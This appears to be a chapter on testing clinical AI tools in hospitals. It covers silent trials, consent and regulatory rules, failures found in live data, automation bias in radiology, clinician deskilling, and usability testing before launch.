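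The FDA exempts some studies of diagnostic devices from its investigational rules. The device must be non-invasive, must not put energy into the body, and must not be used for diagnosis unless doctors confirm the result by an established method. A silent trial will often qualify because nobody acts on the output. A trial of an unapproved sepsis alarm that prompts doctors to give antibiotics at once would be much less likely to qualify. The sponsor makes the first judgement of risk, and the ethics committee can overrule it.

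Under the Common Rule, a US ethics committee can waive consent only if it finds that the study carries no more than minimal risk, that investigators could not practicably do the study without the waiver, and that the waiver won't harm patients' rights or welfare. If the study uses identifiable records, investigators must also show that they could not practicably do it with de-identified ones. Where appropriate, patients should receive relevant information afterwards. The FDA adopted a very similar waiver for the studies it regulates in January 2024. The practicability argument is strong for a deterioration detector, because requiring everyone's consent would exclude patients who are unconscious or too ill to answer, and the tool is meant for them.

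EU law defines a clinical investigation as a systematic investigation involving people to assess a device's safety or performance. It isn't obvious that a silent trial "involves" a patient whose record the software reads, so a maker should get the national authority's view in writing. Data protection law separately lets member states permit research on health records without consent, under safeguards, but that permission doesn't remove any consent requirement in device law.

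In the UK, research that uses only records from ordinary care often needs no ethics committee review if the researchers cannot identify the patients. A hospital may find it hard to keep patients' identities from the researchers in a silent trial, because someone has to link each alarm to what later happened to that patient.

### What the committee should examine

Alarms hidden from staff cannot lead to a needless biopsy. The risks of a silent trial are that data could leak, staff could see the output, or constant requests for data could slow the hospital's record system. Tweedy and colleagues could not measure the load their software put on the record system's server. A committee could reasonably ask for that measurement, and for a rule that stops the trial if the system slows or an alarm reaches the ward.

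A silent trial is usually a step towards live use, so the committee should also ask for estimates of the harm expected in live use. The tool in the earlier example raised 990 false alarms per 10,000 patients. If one in fifty of those led to a biopsy, about 20 patients would have an unnecessary biopsy. The committee also needs an estimate of the harm from missed cases, which depends on whether clinicians will look less carefully when the tool raises no alarm.

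Committees should read the subgroup numbers themselves when they assess fairness. One model caught 83% of emergencies in white children and 57% in Black children. Tweedy and colleagues, who developed it, conclude that it was fair across demographic groups because no difference was statistically significant (p = 0.07 for this one). But the uncertainty range for Black children was 33% to 81%, so the result is compatible with no gap and also with a very large one.

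In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) describe a silent trial at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto of a single-condition detector that uses ultrasound to predict which infants with a swollen kidney will need surgery. They state that sensitivity exceeded 90% in every subgroup, but their table gives no sensitivity for one postcode area, and the 100% figure for girls comes from only six scans of obstructed kidneys. A detector that missed 40% of obstructed kidneys would still have about a 5% chance of catching all six.

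The committee should also know where the records go and who can open them. The SickKids software ran on a local computer and sent nothing over the internet. Many commercial products send data to the maker's servers, so the committee should ask what the maker may keep and whether it can use the data to train new models.

No single checklist covers all this for committees. *Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI* (López Medina, Oliveros-Navarro and colleagues, 2026) compared 46 frameworks and found that 70% addressed transparency but only 24.4% addressed human oversight. The orthopaedic guide usefully adds that, before anyone sees the software's output, developers must document how it handles difficult inputs, such as images distorted by metal. Nichol (2026) reports a multidisciplinary panel's recommendations on the ethics of trials of tools that act without a clinician.

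### Should patients know that software is screening them?

People who favour telling patients about the software usually start from patients' right to decide what happens to them. A patient who doesn't know about the software cannot object to it, ask for a second opinion or report that it seems to have gone wrong. Harvard AIM's *Ethical standards for AI clinical trials* argues that disclosure is the minimum when a trial uses patients' data and may affect clinical decisions, because a waiver of consent can otherwise leave people in a trial without knowing it. As worded, this argument doesn't cover a fully silent trial, which affects no decisions, but it applies once the alarms become visible.

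One argument against telling patients is that hospitals already use a lot of software without announcing it, including the programs in laboratory machines and bedside monitors. If a tool only prompts a second look and ordinary care continues, telling patients gives them little to decide. Disclosure could even hurt them if a hospital or manufacturer later cites the notice to avoid blame for using the tool badly. Almost no patients would learn about the tool from a sentence buried in an admission form.

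*When and what patients need to know about AI in clinical care* (Shaw, Lorenzini and colleagues, 2025) argues that patients often don't need to be told about AI in their care, but that hospitals must seek specific consent when AI makes the decision instead of supporting it, or when patients' data go to a third party. The first exception fits rule-out software well, because nobody looks at the scan after the software clears it. The second would be hard to apply to silent trials, because many tools run on a vendor's servers and asking each patient would bring back the problem of missing patients that justifies waiving consent.

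There is little evidence on what patients want from a tool of this kind. In a SickKids questionnaire, 68% of 44 respondents supported the use of AI in their child's care. Those who didn't were worried that it would replace contact with the doctor or felt they knew too little about it. The questionnaire was unvalidated and the sample small, but the concerns of nearly a third of respondents should not be ignored.

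A public notice costs little and seems right for a silent trial. It should name the tool, explain that staff can't see its output, state where the data go and give a contact for objections. A notice isn't consent, and the hospital shouldn't call it that. If many patients opt out, the investigators should check whether they differ from the rest, since their absence could distort the error rates.

### Running the tool silently

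The procedure has seven steps:

1. Fix the software version, the threshold, the patients to include and the results that would justify going live.
2. Connect the software to the live data it would use in practice.
3. Store the output where the treating staff cannot open it.
4. Log every alarm that would have sounded, with its time and the data behind it, and log every failure.
5. Compare the log with the patients' later diagnoses, which clinicians and reviewers must make without seeing the output.
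6. Repair any faults or change the threshold, then test the new version on new patients.
7. Decide whether to proceed, fix the tool further or stop.

Software can do some of the record-keeping. Campanella, Croken and colleagues (2026), in *STEP*, describe a program, used by three institutions, that runs silent trials of AI for microscope slides. It searches repeatedly for new cases over overlapping periods, so it could easily process a slide twice and inflate the alarm count. To prevent this, it gives each combination of slide and model version its own key and skips any it has already submitted. It also records failed runs, which matter because a tool can miss a patient by never receiving the scan as well as by misreading it.

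For the fifth step, *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) proposes that reviewers establish the earliest and latest times at which the patient's condition could have changed, and the time when staff recognised the change. An alarm before the earliest time is a prediction. If it comes after the latest time but before staff recognised the change, it is evidence that the tool detected the change before they did. An alarm between the earliest and latest times could be either, and the paper proposes leaving it classed as uncertain. This would avoid the main fault in Epic's original label, which dated sepsis by the doctors' response.

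The trial's length should depend on how common the outcome is and how far ahead the tool predicts, according to *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare*. In Philadelphia, there were 99 emergencies in 90 days, and the estimated sensitivity of 73% had a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. By the formula given earlier, reducing that margin to 5 points would take about 300 emergencies, or nine months. A tool that predicts death within six months needs six months of follow-up after its last prediction.

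When the team reconsiders the threshold, small changes to the target can have large effects. In a hypothetical project in the roadmap, allowing three alarms for each true case instead of two raises the total number of alarms over ten months from 72 to 520 and cuts missed cases from 166 to 43. In the SickKids programme described in the roadmap, the clinical team makes the final decision. Clinicians who have spent a year promoting a tool may judge it generously, which is a good reason to write down the required results at the start.

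### Faults that stored data hide

The SickKids kidney detector had an AUROC of 0.90 on stored images. Its AUROC fell to 0.50, no better than guessing, in the first silent trial, which covered 523 kidney scans from 150 patients between August and December 2020. It flagged every kidney, so sensitivity was 100% and specificity was zero.

The team examined three possible causes: the new patients were younger, more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right, and the image format had changed. Giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney barely helped. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. When the team converted the new images to JPEG, the AUROC rose to 0.84 with no other change to the model. No test on the original collection could have found this fault, because all its images had been through the old process.

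The repair fixed the ranking of scans but not the threshold, which still gave a specificity of only 26%. After retraining the model, the team ran a second silent trial on 711 new scans. The version that used age and side had a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 54%, and about one in five flagged scans showed a kidney that needed surgery. That could be acceptable if the tool is used to identify infants who can safely skip invasive tests, but it would be poor if flagged infants go straight to those tests.

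Another common fault is using the wrong time for data entered late. A patient's record may show both when a nurse took a blood pressure reading and when it entered the system. If nurses enter readings 40 minutes late and a tester uses the earlier time, the test will show warnings up to 40 minutes sooner than the software could give them in practice. The roadmap therefore recommends using the time of entry. A silent trial prevents this error because the software receives each reading only after it has been entered.

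The Philadelphia trial shows how much testing on a live data feed can reveal beyond accuracy. The detector, trained on labelled emergencies such as cardiac arrest and unplanned intubation, scored each child every 30 minutes using 550 items from the record. Requests for data sometimes failed, and the software then used the last values it had. Only 0.4% of runs took more than 30 minutes. A version that used just 12 items caught 69% of emergencies, not detectably fewer than the full model's 73%, so it might be a sensible choice for a hospital with unreliable data feeds.

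The detector did worse with children in the first days of their stay. The emergencies it missed happened a median of 25 hours after admission, compared with 151 hours for those it caught. The researchers don't establish why, but the software has less information about a newly admitted child.

A silent trial can also count the alarms staff would receive each day, which published averages may not show. The Philadelphia detector raised 0.21 alarms per patient per day in a unit that usually held 96 children, which suggests about 20 alarms a day. But the researchers calculated a rate for each admission and then averaged the rates, so a two-day stay counted as much as a two-month one. Children who went on to have an emergency set off about one alarm a day, so if such children stay longer, the daily total would be above 20. A hospital should report the total number of alarms per day, including the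 number on the worst day.

### From silence to live use in Toronto

A silent trial cannot show how people respond to an alarm. A nurse may ignore it or miss it while on a break, and a doctor may order tests that don't help the patient. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* therefore leaves benefit and unnecessary follow-up to a separate comparison, such as a randomised trial.

St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto moved CHARTwatch from a silent trial to live use in stages. *From compute to care* (Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues, 2022) describes the system, which predicts death or transfer to intensive care on a 78-bed general medical ward. Its developers trained it on past patients whose outcomes they knew, so it is not strictly an anomaly detector.

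| Stage | Period | Main events |
|---|---|---|
| Stored records | April 2011 to December 2019 | Developers built the model and set the threshold |
| Silent trial | From November 2019 | Planned for four months; the pandemic added six |
| Pilot | From August 2020 | Two of the ward's seven medical teams received alarms |
| Full use | By 20 October 2020 | All teams, the nurses and the palliative care team took part |

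During the silent trial, the hospital changed its test for troponin, a protein that rises after heart damage. The new test used a different scale, so the developers had to convert its results. They also found that the connections to medication records and nurses' notes were unreliable, and removed both sources from the model without loss of accuracy. When COVID-19 patients arrived, the hospital moved wards and created new teams, and the software had to keep track of which patients to score.

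Clinicians had asked for no more than about two false alarms for each true one. The developers aimed for 40% of flagged patients to have a bad outcome, defined broadly to include palliative care and a move to a higher-care unit. On data from the silent period, 30.6% did, or 2.3 false alarms for each true one. The hospital went live anyway, and over the first 19 months the share was 27.2%. Proceeding was defensible because the ward received only 2.6 alarms a day for about 84 patients, but it shows how easily a team can relax a target once a project is well under way.

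The AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.79 in the silent data to 0.76 in live use. A silent trial could not have predicted how staff would respond to alarms, because this could be measured only after launch. The protocol called for vital signs every four hours after an alarm, and staff did this for an average of 65% of alarms in the first few months and 74% between December 2021 and March 2022.

Pou-Prom and colleagues point out that there is no standard way to decide how long a silent trial should last. Their own trial was originally due to end in March 2020, just as the ward's patients and teams changed, but it ran longer by accident.

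### The 2026 review and the CANAIRI proposals

Hospitals run silent trials in very different ways. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* covers work published from 2015 to 2025. Its searches found 891 articles, of which 75 met the criteria, and Campanella and colleagues note that these came from 16 countries. The articles differed in what they counted as a silent evaluation, why they did one and what they reported. Most reported the AUROC, predictive values or similar measures. Far fewer checked the output against what clinicians at the site had established about the patient, and the thoroughness of these checks varied greatly. Few gave much information about the people who would use the tool.

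The researchers whose review appeared in *Nature Health* said in February that no formal guidelines for silent trials exist and that some of the trials used measures with no clinical value (Adelaide University, *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*, 2026). Melissa McCradden, a co-author of the review, calls the silent trial the "algorithm graveyard" in the University of Adelaide's *Project CANAIRI*. Hospitals have little reason to write up tools they abandon at this stage, so the published trials probably also give too favourable a picture.

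McCradden leads CANAIRI, an international collaboration that wants to replace the narrow silent trial with what it calls a translational trial. This would cover the tool's accuracy, how people would work with it, whether it fits the hospital's systems, and its legal, ethical, economic and environmental consequences. McCradden, London and colleagues add in *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (2025) that the silent period is a good time to choose thresholds, check fairness locally and involve patients. According to the University of Adelaide's *Project CANAIRI takes flight* (2025), CANAIRI plans to interview people who run such trials, survey experts to agree on guidance and produce practical materials for hospitals. Its steering group had 30 members in early 2025, and the wider team includes young people, carers and Aboriginal community representatives.

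McCradden would like silent trials to become mandatory. The SickKids result is a strong argument for this, since a tool that flags every patient would otherwise have reached the clinic. But the more a trial has to cover, the fewer hospitals can afford it. A small hospital without data scientists could log alarms for three months and compare them with diagnoses, but it probably couldn't carry out an economic and environmental assessment as well. A short compulsory core, with the rest left to larger centres or the tool's maker, would catch the worst failures and be affordable for most hospitals.

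### When the hidden output is right

The Philadelphia trial sent its predictions to a research server for later analysis. The hidden alarms came one to 24 hours before eight of ten cardiac arrests. At their twice-daily meetings, staff had identified five of the ten children as high-risk, and the unit's existing warning tool had flagged four. The published counts imply that at least one of the eight children had no warning from either the staff or the existing tool.

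Suppose a member of a research team had opened the log and seen such an alarm an hour before the arrest. One position is that the team should stay silent, because the child is still receiving the care that the hospital would have given without the trial. Only 4% of the alarms in Philadelphia were correct, so a team that telephoned the ward about each one would interrupt staff with 24 needless calls for every useful one. It would also, in effect, be using an unproven tool on patients without approval.

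The opposing position is that a doctor who learns that a patient is in danger must act, however the information arrived. The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's statement of research ethics, holds that the search for knowledge can never take precedence over the rights and interests of the individual participant. A doctor who noticed the same danger while passing the bed would call for help, and it seems indefensible to stay silent to protect the study's data.

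Many teams can avoid deciding whether to act on an alarm by locking the log until the patient's outcome is known. This protects the data and needs no extra resources, but it can look like wilful blindness. Teams can respond that a hospital without the tool would have known no more. That defence is good at the start of a trial, when nobody knows whether the alarms mean anything, but it gets weaker as evidence builds up that they do. Locking the log also doesn't remove the decision for slower diseases. If investigators open it after two months and find that the software marked a lung tumour that the radiologist missed, there may still be time to treat it, and the hospital should recall the patient.

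The two sides disagree partly because they have different kinds of evidence in mind. An alarm with a 4% chance of being right is weak grounds for interrupting ward staff. But if a qualified clinician on the trial team sees a bleed on the scan or in the chart, the team has direct evidence of it and the tool's error rate no longer matters. The team should then tell the treating staff, but not if the clinician has reviewed the case and found nothing beyond a high score.

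This rule works best for scans, which a radiologist can re-read in minutes. It works less well for vital signs, because the clinician may see only the same ambiguous numbers that produced the score. At 20 alarms a day and ten minutes each, live checking would also take more than three hours a day, so a team might check only the highest scores. The protocol should specify who checks, how soon, whom they call and what they write down. The ethics committee should approve the protocol, including any decision to lock the log, before the trial begins.

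Alerting ward staff during a silent trial changes its results. If a call to the ward prevents a cardiac arrest, the log will contain an alarm with no arrest after it, which looks like a false alarm. Investigators should report these patients separately and calculate the error rates with and without them. If such calls are frequent, the committee should consider ending the silent stage early and moving to a controlled live test, though it must weigh the rescues against all the false alarms in the same log.

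The protocol should also cover what the hospital tells a family if investigators later find that a hidden alarm preceded a death. In hindsight, that alarm will look far more meaningful than it was at the time, when it was one of about 25 alarms and the other 24 were false. The hospital should still tell the family about it, and explain how many of the alarms were false, before they read about it in a journal.

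## Preparing clinicians to act on alarms and to overrule them

Once staff can see the tool's output, patient safety depends on how the tool and the staff perform together. A hospital can plan for this and test the plan with staff before any patient depends on it.

### What to settle before launch

The clinical team should agree in writing which cases deserve an alarm, who receives it, what that person does and how quickly, and how they record disagreement. With the imaginary head-scan detector, the second radiologist on duty might have 30 minutes to read each marked scan, after which the system pages the duty consultant. A radiologist who finds nothing picks a reason for disagreeing, such as an old scar or a blurred image, and the patient can go home.

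The team should also agree on what counts as success. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* found in interviews that hospital information managers considered an alert successful if it worked as designed and helped the hospital follow regulations or respond to safety events. An alert could meet that definition even if every clinician dismissed it. The clinicians who received the alerts wanted them to change treatment and improve outcomes.

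A voluntary comment box is a poor record of disagreement. *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) describes a suicide risk alert that included a comment box and was designed with the neurologists who would receive it. Clinicians left 40 comments in 596 encounters. They called the alert inappropriate for the patient in only four of them. Yet they chose not to assess the patient in 168 of the 289 encounters in which the alert interrupted them. They may have disagreed or been short of time, and the comments rarely show which. Requiring a one-click reason would reveal more, though hurried staff might click the first option.

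*Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI result and the final decision. Once the diagnosis is known, the team can count how many changes corrected an error and how many introduced one. If radiologists changed 30 wrong readings to right ones and 12 right readings to wrong ones, for example, the tool helped overall, but the 12 need investigation. Clinicians' reasons for changing a decision are also useful. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists gave mixed reasons for changing a rating after seeing the AI output, including that they had overlooked something it showed. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than themselves.

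### Four ways to deliver an alarm

| Design | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pop-up that interrupts the user | Hard to miss | Adds to alarm fatigue |
| Quiet list or icon | Interrupts nobody | Staff may never look at it |
| Nurse or remote team checks alarms first | Fewer false alarms reach the doctor | Takes staff time and may stop a true alarm |
| AI as second reader, after the clinician's own judgement | Leaves a record of what the clinician thought alone | Takes longer and can't prompt anyone to look sooner |

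*Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* reports that pop-ups are the most common form of alert in real use. In a randomised trial at neurology clinics in Tennessee, Walsh's group compared a pop-up with a display that didn't interrupt the clinician. The model, which predicted only suicide risk, flagged encounters when it estimated the patient's risk of attempting suicide within 30 days at 2% or more. Clinicians saw a pop-up in about half of the flagged encounters, and in the rest the words "elevated suicide risk score" appeared in a side panel.

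Clinicians decided to assess the patient's suicide risk in 42% of encounters with the pop-up and 4% of those with the quiet display. The notes contained an assessment for only 63 of the 121 patients whom clinicians had decided to assess after a pop-up. In the previous year, with no prompt, clinicians had documented an assessment in 8% of similar encounters, so the quiet display probably achieved very little. The trial can't show whether the pop-up prevented harm, because neither group had any recorded suicidal thoughts or attempts in the following 30 days.

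The pop-up's advantage may also depend on appearing rarely, since the software flagged only 8% of encounters. A list that doesn't interrupt clinicians is more likely to work when someone is assigned to check it. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models* describes one example, in which a hospital pharmacy team works through a ranked list of patients at risk of harm from their medicines.

Alerting a nurse first can bring a team together quickly. In *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025), a pop-up alerted emergency nurses that a child might have sepsis, and clinicians then called a short team meeting. After the hospital introduced the system, children with sepsis received their first fluids about 17 minutes sooner on average. The mean time to antibiotics fell from 112 to 102 minutes, although the uncertainty range just included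 no change. The study compared care before and after the introduction, so other improvements in care may have contributed, and the effect of the software can't be separated from that of the meeting.

*Implementation of Remote Patient Monitoring and Earlier CERT Activation* reports that patients sent to intensive care by a hospital's emergency team were less severely ill on arrival after the hospital introduced wearable sensors and new procedures. The team may have reached them sooner. But the study covered only patients sent to intensive care, so average severity would also have fallen if the team had begun sending milder cases.

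A screening nurse might spare the doctor most false alarms. In a rough calculation at 1% prevalence, tool A from the earlier example raises 90 true and 990 false alarms per 10,000 patients. Suppose the nurse dismisses 80% of the false alarms and, by mistake, 5% of the true ones. The doctor then receives about 86 true alarms and 198 false ones, so 30% are true instead of 8.3%. However, four or five more cases are missed, and at ten minutes per alarm, the screening takes 180 hours of the nurse's time.

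### Experiments with wrong advice

Automation bias takes two forms, which Faruq and Deoras call errors of commission and omission. An error of commission is following wrong advice, such as ordering a biopsy because the software marked a harmless scar. An error of omission is failing to act without a prompt, such as overlooking a tumour because the software did not mark it. Time pressure makes both more likely.

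In the best-known experiment, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023). The radiologists were shown suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms and deliberately wrong for 12 of the other 40.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
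|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The published results compare the radiologists' ratings after right and wrong suggestions, so they don't show how the radiologists would have rated the same 12 mammograms without any suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review, adds that the experiment used a simulated system, so its figures do not apply directly to clinical practice.

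In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested commercial software on ten readers from England's breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 mammograms alone, then again with the software six weeks later. The researchers had chosen the set to include 14 cancers that the software missed and 14 normal mammograms on which it raised false alarms.

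For the cancers the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% alone to 39% with the software. But on the normal mammograms with false alarms, their specificity rose from 21% to 39%. The software shows a suspicion score beside each mark, and low scores may have reassured the readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram with three marks, scored between 10 and 35 out of 100. Six of the ten readers judged it suspicious alone, but only two did with the software.

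Both changes could instead have occurred because the readers became more reluctant to recall women in the second round, which would have led them to find fewer cancers and raise fewer false alarms. The eye-tracking data only modestly support the idea that the readers searched less carefully. On the missed cancers, they fixed their gaze on 0.44 points per second with the software and 0.47 without it, a small difference compared with the fall in sensitivity.

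Even so, the result allows a useful calculation. Let m be the share of cancers that the software misses, and suppose that readers find 32 percentage points fewer of these when they use it. The software then lowers the total number of cancers found unless it raises detection among the remaining cancers by more than

32 × m ÷ (1 − m) percentage points

To break even, a tool that misses 10% of cancers has to raise detection of the rest by at least 3.6 points, and one that misses 30% has to raise it by at least 13.7 points.

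### Reading order and explanations

Having the clinician judge first should in principle protect against wrong advice. Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation* with six breast radiologists and 200 mammograms. The radiologists read the set alone, then with AI ratings, and finally with both ratings and heatmaps, coloured overlays showing which parts of an image most influenced the model. The researchers secretly changed 30% of the AI ratings by one category. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports how often the changed ratings misled the radiologists.

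| | Reader saw the AI rating first | Reader judged first |
|---|---|---|
| AI rating only | 36.1% (65 of 180) | 33.9% (61 of 180) |
| AI rating and heatmap | 17.8% (32 of 180) | 17.2% (31 of 180) |

Judging first made almost no difference. The first column probably includes some readers who would have made the same mistake alone, while the second counts only correct ratings that readers changed to wrong ones. If anything, this difference makes judging first look more effective than it is.

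The team nevertheless recommends that clinicians do a first reading without the tool, and in an opinion article, *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane calls this the cheapest available protection. A better reason to do it is that the hospital can then count how often clinicians change a right answer to a wrong one because of the tool.

People who make their own judgment before seeing the AI's can still become more accurate overall. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted X-rays before seeing the AI's decision and heatmaps. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong, so the feedback would help on average if the AI was right more than about 26% of the time. For students, who lost 9.6 points when the AI was wrong, that threshold is about 42%.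 But students became 3.4 points less accurate on X-rays that showed disease, a loss that an overall gain in accuracy could hide.

The mammography experiment may overstate how much heatmaps reduce bias. They seemed to halve it, from 36% to 18%, but the reported odds ratio after statistical adjustment, 0.56, implies a fall only to about 24%. The heatmaps also always came in the last session, by which time the readers may have grown warier. The way the researchers created the errors may be a bigger problem. If they changed the rating but left the heatmap as it was, the heatmap could have contradicted the wrong rating and given it away, whereas a model that makes a real mistake is likely to produce a heatmap that matches it. Pesapane warns that a heatmap shows where the model found something but not why, and can make a wrong assessment more convincing.

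### Loss of skill after using AI

Clinicians who rely on a tool may get worse at working without it. Most of the direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, where single-condition software marks possible polyps on live video. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that began using such software in late 2021. The examination date then determined whether the software was on or off. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

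The measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous. In examinations without AI, it fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience doesn't explain the fall.

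The main objection is that the workload changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani suggests that tiredness or shorter appointments could have lowered detection. Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose real skill in three months, though their habits might have changed.

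The examinations with AI give some support to this objection. Their detection rate was 25.3%, also below the 28.4% from before the software was introduced. Busier doctors or lower-risk patients would reduce detection with or without the software. Loss of skill could reduce detection in the examinations with AI only if the software failed to make up for it. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex and still found a fall, but they had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change.

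Two later studies found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used AI, and counted how many examinations found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After removing AI |
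|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The result for the experienced group is less reassuring than it looks, because the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether, whereas the doctors in the Polish study were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary and disappear after the software is removed. Even a temporary loss would matter during a computer failure, when staff have to work without a tool they were using the day before.

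*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) describes a setting closer to that situation. A Japanese centre installed AI in half its examination rooms, so the doctors kept working both with and without it. Detection without AI did not decline over three years. In their *Reply to Henry and East*, the researchers say that studies of lost skill differ too much in length, patients and method for firm conclusions. A hospital can check for lost skill by recording detection rates on days without the tool, starting before launch.

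### Human review as a safeguard

Makers and hospitals often assume that a clinician will catch the tool's errors. This assumption has some basis, because the clinician can see the patient, the history and earlier scans, and is accountable for the decision. In RSNA's *AI Spots More Lesions on Mammograms*, the researcher Gommers describes the risk from wrong AI information as relatively low if radiologists feel accountable and know how to question the software, because it often performs as well as they do.

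Others think clinicians' review of AI results is weakest where patients most need it. In the Science Media Centre's collection, Allan Tucker argues that doctors may find it safer to agree with the software than to defend having overruled it. Jeremy Wolfe, who studies visual search, points out in Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that people miss a larger share of cases as a disease becomes rarer. If 0.4% of women screened have cancer, and a tool has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, only about one in 2,240 mammograms the tool leaves unmarked shows a cancer, so a reader could check unmarked scans for weeks without finding one.

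The experiments suggest that human reviewers catch many AI errors but miss most of them. Taib's readers found 39% of the cancers that the software missed and correctly dismissed 39% of its false alarms. Even the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Pesapane's readers did better, resisting about two-thirds of the altered ratings, but they were reading under test conditions.

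Real tools make fewer errors than the tools in these experiments, so fewer patients would receive wrong advice. But clinicians may not catch a larger share of the errors, because someone who sees wrong advice once a month has fewer chances to become suspicious than someone who sees it in 30% of cases. Disease was also present in half of Pesapane's mammograms and two-thirds of Taib's, far more than in screening, which should have kept the readers alert. None of these experiments tested a nurse with six other patients, so the effect of time pressure on wards remains a reasonable inference.

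The evidence therefore supports human review more for false alarms than for missed cases. An alarm directs attention to a place, and Taib's readers dismissed more false alarms with the software than they avoided alone. When the tool misses a case, nothing prompts a second look, and on those cases the readers did worse with the software than alone. A hospital should not count on clinicians to find most of the cases the tool misses.

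Checking a model's results against other models might help clinicians decide when to doubt them. Stanford HAI describes a system in which five other models check a brain-bleed detector's result and warn the radiologist when they disagree with it. In an analysis of nearly 3,000 scans, the warnings were worthwhile when the detector had reported a bleed, but when it had reported none and bleeds were rare, the false warnings often outweighed the benefit.

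### A usability test before launch

The usability test follows the silent trial and involves the staff who will use the tool and the screen they will see. The law requires some makers to do human factors testing, but they may have tested different staff and a different layout. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that a hospital could copy. Nine radiologists each read 20 brain scans with and without the AI, at least four weeks apart, and half of the scans had at least one false AI finding. In a local version, half the readers should start with the tool and half without it, so that practice doesn't favour either condition.

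The test cases should come from the silent trial's log and include true alarms, false alarms, missed cases and many normal patients. The normal cases matter because a reader who knows that two-thirds of the patients are ill will search harder than usual. Taib's readers took 25 seconds to read an unmarked mammogram, and at that rate 500 cases would take about three and a half hours.

The team must write down the pass marks before anyone sees the results. For the head-scan detector, they might be:

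| What the team tests | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Whether users know what an unmarked scan means | All 30 say that it does not rule out disease |
| Detection of abnormalities the tool misses | No more than 10 percentage points lower with the tool than without |
| Response to false alarms | No more than one in five leads to an unnecessary further test |
| Time to open a marked scan | 95% within 30 minutes, including at night and during shift changes |
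| Recording disagreement | Users give a reason for at least 90% of the alarms they overrule |

These numbers are examples, and a small test can't support very strict ones. If ten readers each see 14 missed cases, the difference between reading with and without the tool has a margin of error of roughly 11 percentage points, even if every reading is independent. The test would detect a fall as large as the one in Taib's study but could easily miss a fall of five points. If all 30 users answer a question correctly, up to about 10% of all staff might still get it wrong.

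Preparing users with stored images is not enough when they also have to collect the data. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes an experiment in which 20 operators used an AI ultrasound tool to scan the same five patients. The tool's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the operator, and the operators' biopsy recommendations did not improve. For a ward monitor, the team should rehearse the whole response with real staff, including what happens when the nurse assigned to receive the alarm is on a break.

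If the tool fails, the team should change the screen, the procedure or the threshold and repeat the test with new cases. More training alone may not be enough. Taib's group wants makers to reduce missed cases without adding marks, because mammograms with four or more marks took 34 seconds to read. Lowering the threshold would reduce missed cases but add marks, so some problems will need a better model.

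### What training should tell users

Training often begins with a demonstration in which the software gets everything right. In Dratsch's experiment, ten correct suggestions in a row served to make the system credible before the wrong ones began. A hospital that demonstrates only successes may produce the same misplaced trust, so the first training session should include false alarms and missed cases from the hospital's own silent trial.

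They should also learn these facts about the tool:

- how many alarms are false for each true one on their ward, and how many patients with the condition the tool misses
- which findings it cannot detect, and what the lack of an alarm means
- the patients, scanners and situations in which it does worse, such as children in their first days in hospital
- whether a score can be read as a probability
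- what to do when the tool is unavailable.

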